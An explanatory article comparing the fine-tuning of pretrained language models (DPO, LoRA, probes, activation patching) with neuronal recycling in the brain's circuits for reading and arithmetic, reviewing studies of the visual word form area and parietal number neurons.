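# Fine-tuning of pretrained neural networks compared with the brain's recycling of older circuits for reading and arithmetic

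## What neuronal recycling and fine-tuning are

Neuronal recycling is a hypothesis in cognitive neuroscience about how people acquire skills, such as reading and arithmetic, that are too recent for evolution to have equipped the brain for them. Fine-tuning is a machine learning technique in which developers take a neural network that has already had long, general training and train it further on something narrower. In both cases, the system already has a lot of structure when it learns the new skill. Researchers in both fields are still investigating how much of that structure survives and how far it determines what the system can learn next, and a few now study these questions together.

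### The reading puzzle and the recycling hypothesis

Writing is about 5,400 years old. Evolution could hardly have built a brain area for it in that time, especially since only a small minority of people could read for most of that period. Yet skilled readers use nearly the same patch of cortex wherever they grew up and whichever script they learned. This patch, in the left ventral visual cortex on the underside of the brain towards the back, is called the visual word form area (VWFA) because it responds strongly to written words in people who can read. Similarly, arithmetic and other number tasks activate the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, whatever numerals a culture uses.

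*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010), a survey of theories about how brain circuits take on new functions, describes two possible explanations for how people learn to read. One is that people have general-purpose learning machinery and a cortex plastic enough to take on almost any function. This explains why people can learn to read at all, but not why reading uses the same part of the cortex in different people. The other is that the cortex already contains circuits that do most of what the new skill needs.

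In *Cultural recycling of cortical maps* (*Neuron*, 2007), the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen argue that a cultural skill requires a "neuronal niche", an existing circuit whose function is already close to what the skill needs and which is plastic enough to devote much of its resources to the new use. The skill partly takes over this older circuit, called the precursor, and inherits its limits.

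Neuronal recycling predicts that a given skill should occupy roughly the same place in everyone's brain, since everyone has the same few suitable circuits. The skill itself should also vary less across cultures than it otherwise might, because scripts that the cortex handles badly would tend to die out. Anderson cites work by Changizi and colleagues that fits this second prediction. Across the world's writing systems, a letter averages three strokes, and the ways in which strokes meet (in a T or a Y, for example) occur with consistent frequencies.

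A skill should be harder to learn the further it is from its precursor and the more complex it is. In Anderson's reading, the more the circuit has to change, the more likely learning is to disrupt its other functions. A skill very close to the circuit's existing biases can be learned easily and with little disruption, but it is also less likely to be new unless it combines old capacities in a new way.

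The remaining prediction is that the older function should suffer small losses. Kolinsky and Fernandes (2014), in *A cultural side effect*, looked for such a loss in object recognition. The visual system treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps in recognizing animals but makes it harder to tell *b* from *d*, so readers of the Latin alphabet have to unlearn or suppress the habit. The study asked adults whether two pictures showed the same object, regardless of orientation. With graspable objects such as hammers, people who had learned to read at school took 591 milliseconds on average when the pictures were identical and 625 when one was mirrored. Illiterate adults took 826 milliseconds in both cases. The groups were small (15 and 17 people) and the illiterate adults were slower and more variable throughout, but the result suggests a loss of tens of milliseconds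 in a task that readers still perform almost perfectly.

Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), including Dehaene, restate the narrow sense of "recycling" in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*. In this sense, a circuit is recycled only if it keeps at least some of its original function and the way it works constrains what the brain can most easily learn.

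A circuit can be reused without giving up its earlier function. Anderson's massive redeployment hypothesis is that evolution has kept assigning old circuits to further tasks. He stresses that a circuit can gain a use with little or no local change, by forming new functional connections to other circuits. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven task domains and found that a typical cortical region is active in nine of the eleven domains.

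In replacement, the opposite extreme, tissue that has lost its usual function, or never had the chance to perform it, takes on another, and the old function neither survives nor affects the result. Rajalingham and colleagues leave open how much of learning is of this kind, and cite a 1990 experiment in which Roe and colleagues induced a map of visual space in primary auditory cortex. The idea that one function "takes over" another's territory is disputed. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a review of the evidence, concludes that such take-overs are not a distinct form of plasticity. That conclusion fits partial recycling better than complete replacement.

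### How a language model works and how developers train it

A large language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Nearly all such models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Small models have a dozen or so layers, and some large ones have around a hundred.

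Each layer contains attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that a pronoun's position can receive information about the noun it stands for. The MLPs then work on each position separately. Both add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, without overwriting anything. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes this stream as a communication channel that the heads read from and write to. After the last layer, the network converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

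Attention heads often develop specialized roles during training, without anyone programming them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) recounts that Clark and colleagues found separate heads in BERT, an early transformer, that linked verbs to their direct objects, nouns to their determiners, and prepositions to their objects, with over 75% accuracy.

The network contains two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the values the network computes for each input. The rough counterparts in a brain are synapses for weights and firing rates for activations.

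Pretraining starts from random weights. As the network processes an enormous body of text, an optimization procedure repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning makes the same kind of small shifts, but it starts from the pretrained weights and usually runs for a much shorter time on narrower material. By default, no rule protects existing circuits. A circuit survives only if the new training changes it little or in ways that preserve its function.

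The training signal can take several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts together with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a person or another model has judged one to be better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this quantity for each pair:

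loss = −log σ(β · (g₊ − g₋))

Here g₊ is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to its probability in a frozen copy of the starting network, and g₋ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how large a gap between g₊ and g₋ is enough. The network has to move less from its starting point when β is larger. Because the loss depends only on this gap, training can reduce it while lowering the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

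In reinforcement learning, the network generates answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This depends on what the network can already produce. If every attempt at a problem fails and gets the same score, there is no better attempt to make more probable.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which weights can change, and developers can combine it with any of these signals. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The network then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, then B has eight columns, A has eight rows, and together they contain 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. A correction this small can still change the output a good deal.

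Prompt-tuning leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and learns only some extra input vectors for the task. *Fine-tuned vs. Prompt-tuned Supervised Representations* (2023) compares it with full fine-tuning as a model of the brain, on the reasoning that full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features while people keep many skills at once. The paper tests how well each kind of network helps identify, from a person's brain activity, the language stimulus that evoked it. Full fine-tuning did not do significantly better than prompt-tuning on any of ten language tasks. This is weak evidence about how brains learn, since a tie between the two methods would also fit that result.

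### Circuits, probes and patching

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a network has to combine "Eiffel" with "Tower", retrieve the city and carry it to the last position, where it predicts the next word. The attention heads and feed-forward blocks that do this, together with the connections between them, form a circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small language model, and reports a high degree of overlap. So a network can show reuse, in something like Anderson's sense, before it is fine-tuned.

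A linear probe tests whether a layer of the network encodes particular information. The researcher records the layer's activations for many sentences about landmarks and trains a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum, to predict the landmark's city from those activations. If the classifier also succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer encodes the city in a form that later layers could easily use.

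Neuroscientists do the same with neurons. Rajalingham and colleagues recorded from 510 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys with no training on letters. From these recordings, they could tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They add that this does not show that the brain reads the information out in this way. Similarly, a probe can find information in a network that no later component uses.

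Activation patching tests for use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, takes the Eiffel Tower as its example. The experiment needs three runs:

1. The network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
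2. It processes "The Colosseum is in", which normally leads to "Rome".
3. It processes the Colosseum sentence again, but at one layer and one position the researcher puts in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change, but if it stays "Rome", the relevant information lies elsewhere. Researchers repeat this over layers, positions and pairs of sentences to map which activations affect the answer. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) therefore treats the importance that patching reveals as causal, not just correlational.

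Patching also works between two networks. Fine-tuning normally leaves the network's layout unchanged, so a researcher can save an activation from the pretrained version and insert it at the same place in the fine-tuned one.

### Install, suppress, mask and remove

Suppose developers fine-tune this network until it answers "I do not know" whenever someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is. A user would think the network had lost the fact, but three different states of the network could produce this answer.

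Fine-tuning may have suppressed the mechanism that retrieves the city. In that case the mechanism still exists but is less active, and amplifying its activity brings "Paris" back. Fine-tuning may instead have masked the mechanism, so that it runs exactly as before but something later in the network blocks or overrides its result. One kind of mask is a wrapper, a small, localized change that transforms the result of a pretrained capability and leaves the capability in place. (A capability here is a computation whose result can be read out somewhere inside the network, whether or not it shows in the output.) Finally, fine-tuning may have removed the mechanism, leaving nothing to amplify or uncover.

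Researchers use a relearning test to tell removal from the other two. They train the fine-tuned network on the old task again and compare its learning speed with that of a network that never had the capability. They need the comparison because a language model learns most facts about cities quickly, building on what it already knows. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that a fact survived fine-tuning unless a similar model that never had the fact learns it more slowly.

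| State of the old mechanism | Probe at the mechanism | Copying in its activity from the pretrained network | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Finds the city, but from a weaker signal | Restores "Paris" | Faster than first learning |
| Masked | Finds the city as well as before | Changes nothing, because the override comes later | Faster than first learning |
| Removed | Does not find the city | Can restore "Paris", because the copied activity already contains it | No faster than first learning |

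The third column shows why patching alone is not enough. A successful patch from the pretrained network proves that the later stages still work, but the probe and the relearning test are needed to show whether the fine-tuned network could still retrieve the city by itself. In real cases, a mechanism can also be partly damaged and partly overridden.

Installing a behaviour means giving a network one that its pretrained version could not produce. A clear case would be teaching it the location of a tower that opened after pretraining ended. The evidence for installation is that no prompt tried on the pretrained network produces the answer and no probe finds it there. This evidence is provisional, because a better prompt might succeed.

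### The proposed correspondence

In this comparison, evolution and early development correspond to pretraining, and schooling corresponds to fine-tuning. The visual cortex of a child who cannot yet read corresponds to a pretrained network, and its object-recognition circuits correspond to the circuits that pretraining produced. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024), Agrawal and Dehaene trained an image-recognition network on 1,000 categories of pictures and then on the same pictures plus 1,000 written words "to mimic a child's learning process". An earlier study led by Dehaene, summarized in CEA's *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), also used pictures first and words second. Language models are pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for a narrower task or reward. The distance between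 a skill and its precursor in the brain corresponds to the difference between what fine-tuning requires and what the pretrained circuits already compute. The small losses that Dehaene and Cohen expect in the older function correspond to losses in the network's pretrained abilities.

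## Learning to read and the visual word form area

By the time children start school, their visual cortex already has patches that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, tools or places. Learning to read adds a patch for written words, the visual word form area (VWFA). There is fairly good evidence that neuronal recycling explains the VWFA's location and inherited limits. Researchers disagree more about what happens to the tissue's earlier function, especially whether words take space from other categories.

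### Why words land where they do

The VWFA lies in and around a groove on the underside of the left hemisphere. *Neural responses of the anterior ventral occipitotemporal cortex in developmental dyslexia* cites early work by Cohen and colleagues, who found that its position varied across healthy brains with a standard deviation of only about half a centimetre.

*Beyond the Visual Word Form Area* (Dȩbska, Wójcik and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of European alphabets, Chinese characters, and Japanese kana and kanji. The visual word form area is in much the same place in the left hemisphere for all of these scripts. However, readers of Chinese and other logographic scripts use the matching area in the right hemisphere more than readers of alphabets do, perhaps because the characters are visually more complex.

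Part of the explanation is that people read with the centre of their gaze, where vision is sharpest, and the outer strip of the ventral visual cortex, which contains the VWFA, mainly represents that part of the visual field. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, lists this bias towards central vision among the properties that suit the tissue to reading. *Development differentially sculpts receptive fields across early and high-level human visual cortex* reports that, in the left hemisphere, the regions that respond to written characters became more biased towards central vision between childhood and adulthood. Reading may therefore strengthen the bias that made this tissue suitable for it.

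A reader must also recognize the same letter in different sizes, fonts and positions. Responses depend less and less on these details from the back of the ventral cortex to the front. Dehaene and others have proposed that the back of the word region handles single letters, the middle pairs and triplets, and the front whole words. In line with this, Dȩbska and colleagues cite recordings in which responses selective for letters came about 60 milliseconds before responses selective for words.

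*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) also attributes the area's location to a preference for line junctions, the places where strokes meet, and to connections with the areas that handle spoken language. The connections may matter most for the exact position. Blind people who read Braille by touch activate the same site as sighted readers, which neither sharp central vision nor a preference for line junctions can explain. In another experiment in Dȩbska and colleagues' review, adults learned new written characters, and the area preferred these characters only when they stood for speech sounds, not when they were paired with tones or noise.

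Researchers have also tested whether changing what letters look like moves reading away from its usual place in the brain. In *The VWFA is the home of orthographic learning*, Martin and Durisko (2019) used an alphabet made of pictures of houses, and learning it still involved the VWFA. In a similar study that Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues cite, adults learned letters made from faces. The words activated the left side of the brain, although faces usually produce a stronger response on the right. The active site was slightly further forward and closer to the midline than the normal VWFA, and the learners did worse than a group who had learned Korean letters. So the letters' appearance shifts the location slightly and affects how well people learn, but reading still develops on the left.

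Age also affects how easily the tissue changes. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues describe an experiment in which young and adult monkeys both learned to recognize letters and numerals, but only the young ones developed a cortical response specific to the symbols. They also followed one illiterate adult for two years while he or she learned to read. The VWFA emerged slowly, over many months, whereas in six-year-olds it takes two to four months of school.

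### Damage and stimulation

A region can respond to words without being necessary for reading them. The classic evidence that reading depends on the lower occipitotemporal cortex is a case that the French neurologist Déjerine published in 1892 (recounted in Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015, *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*). After damage to this region, a patient known as Monsieur C. could no longer read, although he could still write and had no other cognitive disorder.

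Natural brain damage is rarely confined to one small region, so stimulation is a useful check. Dȩbska and colleagues describe a study in which directly disrupting activity in the left mid-fusiform gyrus, the ridge beside the VWFA's groove, impaired the perception of words and letters.

Some patients with damage at or near the VWFA can still read slowly, letter by letter, partly by using parietal areas involved in attention. Beginners seem to rely on the same areas. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned children and found that parietal responses to words rose during the first months of school and then faded, while the response at the centre of the VWFA kept growing.

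### What the visual cortex of an untrained monkey can already do

The recycling hypothesis requires a precursor that is useful for reading before anyone learns to read. Rajalingham and colleagues looked for one in macaques and found that a simple classifier could distinguish words from nonsense strings using activity in the inferior temporal cortex. With about 250 sites, the classifier matched the 72% median score of baboons trained on the task. As a control, they tested the classifier on activity in V4, which supplies most of the inferior temporal cortex's input. It scored only 57% using 277 sites there.

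The classifier's pattern of errors also correlated with the baboons' at 0.64, close to the 0.67 between a typical baboon and the rest of its group. The correlation for V4 was 0.11. The classifiers learned quickly, needing a median of 48 examples across 30 letter and word tasks.

None of this required an area specialized for words. No site strongly preferred words or nonsense strings. About 10% of sites weakly preferred one or the other, and these sites did not cluster together. A typical site responded to many letters. The sum of its responses to the four letters of a string explained only a small part of its response to the whole string, so combinations of letters mattered too.

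These results support a version of recycling in which the visual features already exist and learning mostly involves finding a way to read them out. The useful signals were spread across the recording sites, so the results show why the ventral visual cortex suits reading but not why human readers come to rely on one small part of it. The task was also purely visual, since macaques do not know what English words mean.

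### Mirror images as an inherited limit

The precursor's similar response to mirror images can also interfere with learning to read. Some neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex respond in much the same way to a shape and its left-right mirror image, but differently to its upside-down image. This would explain why children who are learning to read confuse *b* with *d*.

Rajalingham and colleagues checked whether their classifiers had a similar tendency. They scored all 325 pairs of different letters by how closely one letter resembled the other when flipped left-right and when flipped up-down. The average correlation between the classifiers' outputs was 0.11 for pairs that matched best under a left-right flip and −0.03 for pairs that matched best under an up-down flip. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the letter images contained no exact mirror pairs. The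 researchers call the evidence modest and recommend a dedicated experiment.

In people, the visual word region seems to help overcome the habit of treating mirror images as the same. Fernandes and Kolinsky summarize an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over the left occipitotemporal cortex while literate Japanese adults judged whether two stimuli were the same. The results showed that this cortex has a causal role in telling a written word from its mirror image.

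It is less clear how the region learns to distinguish mirror-image letters, because their shapes alone provide little signal for separating them. *How does literacy break mirror invariance in the visual system* proposes that the necessary signal comes from outside vision. A *b* and a *d* stand for different sounds, and a child says them with different mouth movements and writes them with different hand movements. Feedback from the speech and motor systems could make the visual responses to the two letters more distinct. Children usually need three or four years of practice before the link between letters and sounds becomes automatic.

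The side effects seem narrow. Santi and colleagues studied a large group of children in their first school years and found that learning to read did not affect their scores on general tests of visual skill. Fernandes and Kolinsky suggest that literacy affects only the visual properties that conflict with reading. That would fit the very small delay readers showed with mirrored pictures of familiar objects such as hammers.

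### Letters that fit the visual system

Changizi and colleagues attribute the regularities they found in strokes and junctions to pressure on scripts to suit the visual system. They argue that the junctions common in the world's scripts are also common in natural scenes. For example, where one object partly hides another, their outlines often meet in a T, and three edges of a box meet in a Y. A visual system that uses such junctions to recognize objects would already have most of what it needs to recognize letters.

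Scripts have tended to move from pictures towards abstract shapes, as Egyptian writing did between hieroglyphs and the later demotic script. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues also speculate that successful letters don't look like faces or tools because cortical tissue is already committed to those categories. The poorer results with face-shaped letters fit this idea.

A weakness of the historical evidence is that abstract strokes are also quicker to write than pictures, so Egyptian writing could have changed to suit scribes as much as readers. Experiments in which adults learn invented scripts can separate these explanations, because the learners don't have to write anything.

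### Whether the area is for words, and what it was for before

Many researchers object to the name "visual word form area". Dȩbska and colleagues cite an influential critique listing other tasks that activate the same coordinates, including naming colours and objects, reading Braille and listening to words. In one later study, the area responded just as much when people named pictures as when they named words. In another, it responded more to landscapes with a symbolic meaning, such as the Eiffel Tower standing for Paris, than to an unknown tall building.

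One reply is that readers cannot help thinking of spellings when they hear words. When people had to decide whether a spoken item was a real word, the area responded in those who could read but not in those who couldn't. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because the area also responds in rhyming tasks and other speech tasks that don't require spelling. Dębska and colleagues conclude that the area combines language with abstract forms that carry meaning, whether people see, hear or touch them.

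Supporters of recycling can also reply that they would expect responses to objects if the tissue keeps part of its earlier function. That is fair, but it makes a lack of specificity weak evidence for either side. Braille is harder for them to explain. If touch can drive the area just as well as vision can, the area may be useful for reading less because of its role in object vision than because of its position between perception and language.

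A different objection is that the tissue had no earlier function to recycle. Lachmann and van Leeuwen, whose position Fernandes and Kolinsky summarize, see reading as a new coordination of existing abilities. They argue that people could always look at a figure part by part, and that learning to read makes this the preferred way of looking at letters. The visual word form area's responses before children learn to read give this view some support. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) found that the area responded about equally to words, faces and cars in preschool children.

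However, a cortical area can be useful without being selective for any category. The macaques' inferior temporal cortex was not selective for words, yet it contained enough information to classify them. The earlier function may have been a general analysis of shape, which is useful for recognising any category. This matters for the dispute over competition because nearly all the studies measure category selectivity. They can show that a patch of cortex now responds more strongly to words than to limbs, but they reveal much less about whether it still analyses shapes as it did before.

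### What other categories lose

Researchers first suspected that the visual word form area (VWFA) had responded to faces before people learned to read. Recognizing faces and reading words both require people to distinguish between very similar items (two men of about the same age, or *hair* and *lair*), and both depend on central vision. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues compared illiterate adults, people who had learned to read as adults, and people who had learned as children. Better readers had a stronger response to written words at the VWFA. Their response to faces was slightly weaker at that site and much stronger on the right side of the brain.

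The peak response to faces was the same in literate and illiterate adults, and the response was weaker in literate adults only 8 to 12 millimetres away from the peak. The two groups also differ in ways other than literacy, and averaging over many brains can make neighbouring regions appear to overlap.

To avoid these problems, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned the same ten six-year-olds about every two months, from the end of kindergarten to the end of the first school year, and scanned eight of them once more a year later. At the start, none could read more than seven words a minute. In the scanner, the children looked at images of houses, objects, faces, bodies, words and numbers, and pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared.

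The researchers identified the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that preferred words in the last scans and checked how they had responded in earlier ones. An average child had 172 of these voxels, totalling about 1.4 cubic centimetres. Before school, the voxels had no preference for words. They responded somewhat to tools (0.51 on the scanner's scale) and bodies (0.32), and hardly at all to houses (0.11) or faces (0.09). As the response to words grew, these weaker responses did not change. The patches for other categories didn't move or shrink either.

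This led the team to revise the recycling hypothesis. In the 2018 version, some patches of a young child's visual cortex are already committed to a category, while others are still labile, meaning easy to change. Learning to read makes labile patches respond to words and leaves the committed ones unchanged. Because a single voxel can contain both kinds, it can keep its response to tools while gaining a stronger one to words. Another possibility is that the same neurons represent tools and words in independent patterns of activity. The scans, at a resolution of three millimetres, could not distinguish between these explanations.

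In this version, reading still competes with face and object recognition for cortex, but by blocking the expansion of their regions. If a child doesn't learn to read, the face and object regions gradually spread into the labile patches. In a child who reads, those patches already respond to words, so the face region expands mainly in the right hemisphere. This explains why illiterate adults have more face activity at the VWFA's site even though children's word voxels never preferred faces. In the ten children, the right hemisphere's response to faces also grew with reading speed.

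The claim that responses to words develop in uncommitted tissue has the weakest support. In a direct test, the voxels that later responded to words were no less specialized before school than the voxels around them. Ten children may also be too few to reveal a small loss of response to another category.

#### The case of the limbs

The children in that study saw pictures of headless bodies, but not of separate hands, arms or legs. Nordt, Gomez and colleagues included limbs as a separate category in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* (2020). They scanned 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, in 128 sessions over one to five years.

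In the left hemisphere, the volume of cortex that responded most strongly to words doubled, from about 500 cubic millimetres at ages 5 to 9 to about 1,000 at ages 13 to 17. Over the same years, the volume that responded most strongly to limbs halved. On the left, the word area gained about 4.1 cubic millimetres a month and the limb area lost about 3.8. Face areas grew, and the response to whole bodies did not clearly change. In Stanford News (2021), Nordt said the finding challenged the theory that new representations form on uncommitted cortex.

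A region can become less selective for limbs because it responds less to limbs or because it responds more to other things. In the tissue that the word region gained, the response to words rose and the response to limbs did not change significantly. The stronger response to words cannot fully explain the drop in limb selectivity there, because selectivity still fell when Nordt and colleagues left words out of the comparison. In the tissue that the limb region lost, the response to limbs fell and the response to adult faces rose, with no evidence of a change in the response to words. The evidence that limb tissue shifted its response towards faces is therefore more direct than the evidence that it shifted towards words.

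The two longitudinal studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes the tissue that became selective for words in Nordt's study as having been only weakly selective for limbs, with some of it not selective for anything. The children in the 2018 study weren't shown hands, so the voxels that responded to tools and bodies might have responded to hands as well.

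Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues (2026), in *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood*, repeated the comparison with 21 children aged 10 to 12 and 20 adults. In the left ventral cortex, the children again had more limb-selective voxels than the adults. Adults had more voxels that preferred pseudowords (pronounceable strings that aren't words), although this difference fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and there was no difference for real words. Cohnen and colleagues suggest that pseudowords produce more activity in adults because adults search through more known words before finding no match. If so, some of the growth in "word" selectivity could reflect a larger vocabulary rather than more cortex becoming selective for words.

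They also found the same decline outside the ventral cortex, on the side of the left temporal lobe, where the limb region averaged 718 voxels in children and 357 in adults. Children look at hands more than adults do, and adults look more at text, so the brain's response to limbs may fall simply because people pay less attention to limbs as they grow up. Cohnen and colleagues point out that this would not explain why the decline is stronger on the left, where reading develops. Still, if limb selectivity also falls where nobody has shown recycling, a fall beside the VWFA is weaker evidence that words caused it.

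#### Evidence from teaching

Random assignment can separate the effects of learning to read from everything else that happens to children at school age, which observing them at school can't do. Yeatman and colleagues randomly assigned children of about five to one of two summer programmes, each with three hours of teaching a day for two weeks. One taught letters, their sounds and simple decoding. The other taught vocabulary, grammar and listening, without any text. Before and after the programmes, the researchers measured the children's responses to words, faces and cars with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

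The programmes had different effects on the response to words relative to cars at the site of the future VWFA, mainly because the response to words fell in the children who had no letter training. In the letter group, it rose only slightly, and not significantly. The researchers then checked whether the children whose response to words grew most had the largest losses elsewhere. They found the opposite in the letter group, where changes in the responses to words and faces had a correlation of +0.48.

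That is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple trade-off at the very start of reading. Two weeks of lessons did not produce a word-selective response, so there was little word area to compete with anything else. The positive correlation could also come from a general change in the strength of a child's responses between the two sessions, which would hide a small trade-off. The children were also not shown pictures of limbs, so the study could not test for a trade-off between words and limbs.

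A study of a longer reading programme had a similar result for faces. Mitchell, Yablonski and colleagues (2025), in *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia*, scanned 44 children with dyslexia who took the programme and 46 other children, up to five times in a year. The programme improved reading and enlarged the VWFA, while the face regions stayed the same size and the VWFA's response to objects did not fall. Mitchell and colleagues estimated that even if the children were taught enough to close the gap in reading scores, their VWFA would still be smaller than that of typical readers.

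Any loss too slow for such studies to detect should appear in adults who have read for decades. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Literacy was associated with stronger responses in early visual areas to images other than text, and it did not reduce the extent of the response to any of these images. The activity patterns for text and faces were more alike in readers than in non-readers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, the regions for faces, houses and tools had the same size and location whether or not people could read. This contradicts the 2010 finding by Dehaene's group that the face region lost some of its edges. It is also hard to reconcile with blocking,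 which implies that readers have a smaller face region on the left.

#### Where the dispute stands

By 2026, studies of ordinary children had given little support to the idea that words directly displace faces. The two may still compete when cortical space is limited. Yeatman and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of such competition in the left hemisphere after surgeons had removed visual cortex from the right.

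The dispute is now mostly about cortex that responds to limbs. Cohnen and colleagues report that a recent longitudinal study by Dalski and colleagues followed children from before school to the end of the first year and found that limb selectivity fell in the word regions as word selectivity rose. Dalski's group suggests that this tissue connects what children see to language, first for hands, which young children use a great deal to communicate, and later for text. On this account, the tissue keeps much the same function but applies it to different visual input, which is closer to the original idea of recycling than to a competition between categories.

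Finer scans could show whether the same neurons respond to words and limbs, or different neurons within the same voxels. Cohnen and colleagues want future studies to track what children look at as well as how their brains change. A randomized test over several years would settle the causal question, but it would mean withholding reading lessons from half of the children.

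## Learning arithmetic and the parietal sense of number

Adults, infants, monkeys and crows can all tell which of two groups is larger without counting. Much of the circuit behind this ability lies in the intraparietal sulcus. Dehaene and Cohen propose that arithmetic recycles this circuit, along with a neighbouring one that tracks positions in space. The quantity circuit already deals with roughly the same subject as arithmetic, whereas the circuit recycled for reading did not originally deal with writing.

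### Neurons that prefer a number

Some neurons in a macaque's intraparietal sulcus and prefrontal cortex fire most when the animal sees one particular number of items. A neuron that prefers four fires less for three or five dots, and less again for two or seven. *The Calculating Brain* (Nieder, 2025) reviews recordings of these neurons. They respond to the number of dots regardless of how the dots look or whether they appear together or one after another. The prefrontal cortex has more of these neurons, but those in the sulcus respond first, which suggests that the brain extracts number in the sulcus. The neurons are also present in monkeys with no number training, as they would have to be if they are a precursor to learned arithmetic.

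The neurons respond to a wider range of numbers the larger their preferred number is. On a logarithmic scale, though, their response curves are close to ordinary bell curves of equal width. A simple model of this is:

response = exp(−(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ²)

Here n is the number of items shown, p is the neuron's preferred number, and σ sets the width of the curve. If σ is 0.25, for example, a neuron that prefers 8 responds to 10 items at 67% of its maximum. A neuron that prefers 16 responds equally strongly to 20 items, because ln 10 − ln 8 and ln 20 − ln 16 are both 0.22. Telling 8 from 10 should therefore be about as hard as telling 16 from 20. Telling 16 from 18 should be harder than telling 8 from 10, although both pairs differ by two, because the neuron that prefers 16 responds to 18 items at 89% of its maximum.

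In this model, the difficulty of telling two numbers apart depends on their ratio, a pattern known as Weber's law, and human behaviour largely follows it. Newborns can distinguish 4 items from 12 but not 4 from 8. Five-month-olds can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 1:2, six-year-olds 5:6, and adults 9:10.

Brain scans suggest that people have similar neurons. When someone sees 16 dots again and again, activity in the intraparietal sulcus falls. It recovers when the number changes, more so the further the new number is from 16. Researchers found the same pattern in children of three and four, before they start school.

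It is less certain that the intraparietal sulcus supports the sense of number alone. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found neurons whose activity changes steadily as the number of items goes from 2 to 32. The researchers suggest that these neurons may provide input to neurons that prefer a particular number. A later experiment used drugs to inactivate the sulcus in monkeys, and the results did not support a unique causal role for it in judging visual number (*Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*). The precursor of arithmetic may therefore be a wider network that includes the prefrontal cortex.

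### What the code predicts for written digits

If digits get their meaning from a logarithmic code, people should be slower to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 2 and 3, because the ratio of 8 to 9 is closer to one. This is called the size effect, and nothing about the digits' shapes would produce it. People should also be slower with 8 and 9 than with 2 and 9, which is called the distance effect. Adults show both effects with digits, though more weakly than with dots.

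These effects might instead arise because number symbols form a network of associations, like words in a mental dictionary. People would respond faster to small numbers because they meet them more often, and neighbouring numbers would interfere with each other because their associations are stronger. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026) tested the two theories against each other in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*. If both effects come from one logarithmic code, people with a large distance effect should also have a large size effect, which the association theory gives no reason to expect.

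In the first of their three experiments, 33 adults compared quantities from 11 to 99 with 55. The two effects were correlated for sets of dots but not for written numbers. A logarithmic code should also make responses slower above 55 than below it, because 99 is only 1.8 times 55, while 55 is five times 11. With dots, people averaged 815 milliseconds above 55 and 743 below. With written numbers, they were slightly faster above 55, averaging 556 milliseconds compared with 568 below.

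These results favour the association theory, but some evidence does not. Response times to written numbers changed more steeply with distance from 55 for numbers below it than for numbers above it, as expected if the scale is compressed. Garsmeur and colleagues also found a correlation between the two effects in a subsample who clearly showed both. Still, a distance effect with digits is weaker evidence for recycling than researchers once thought.

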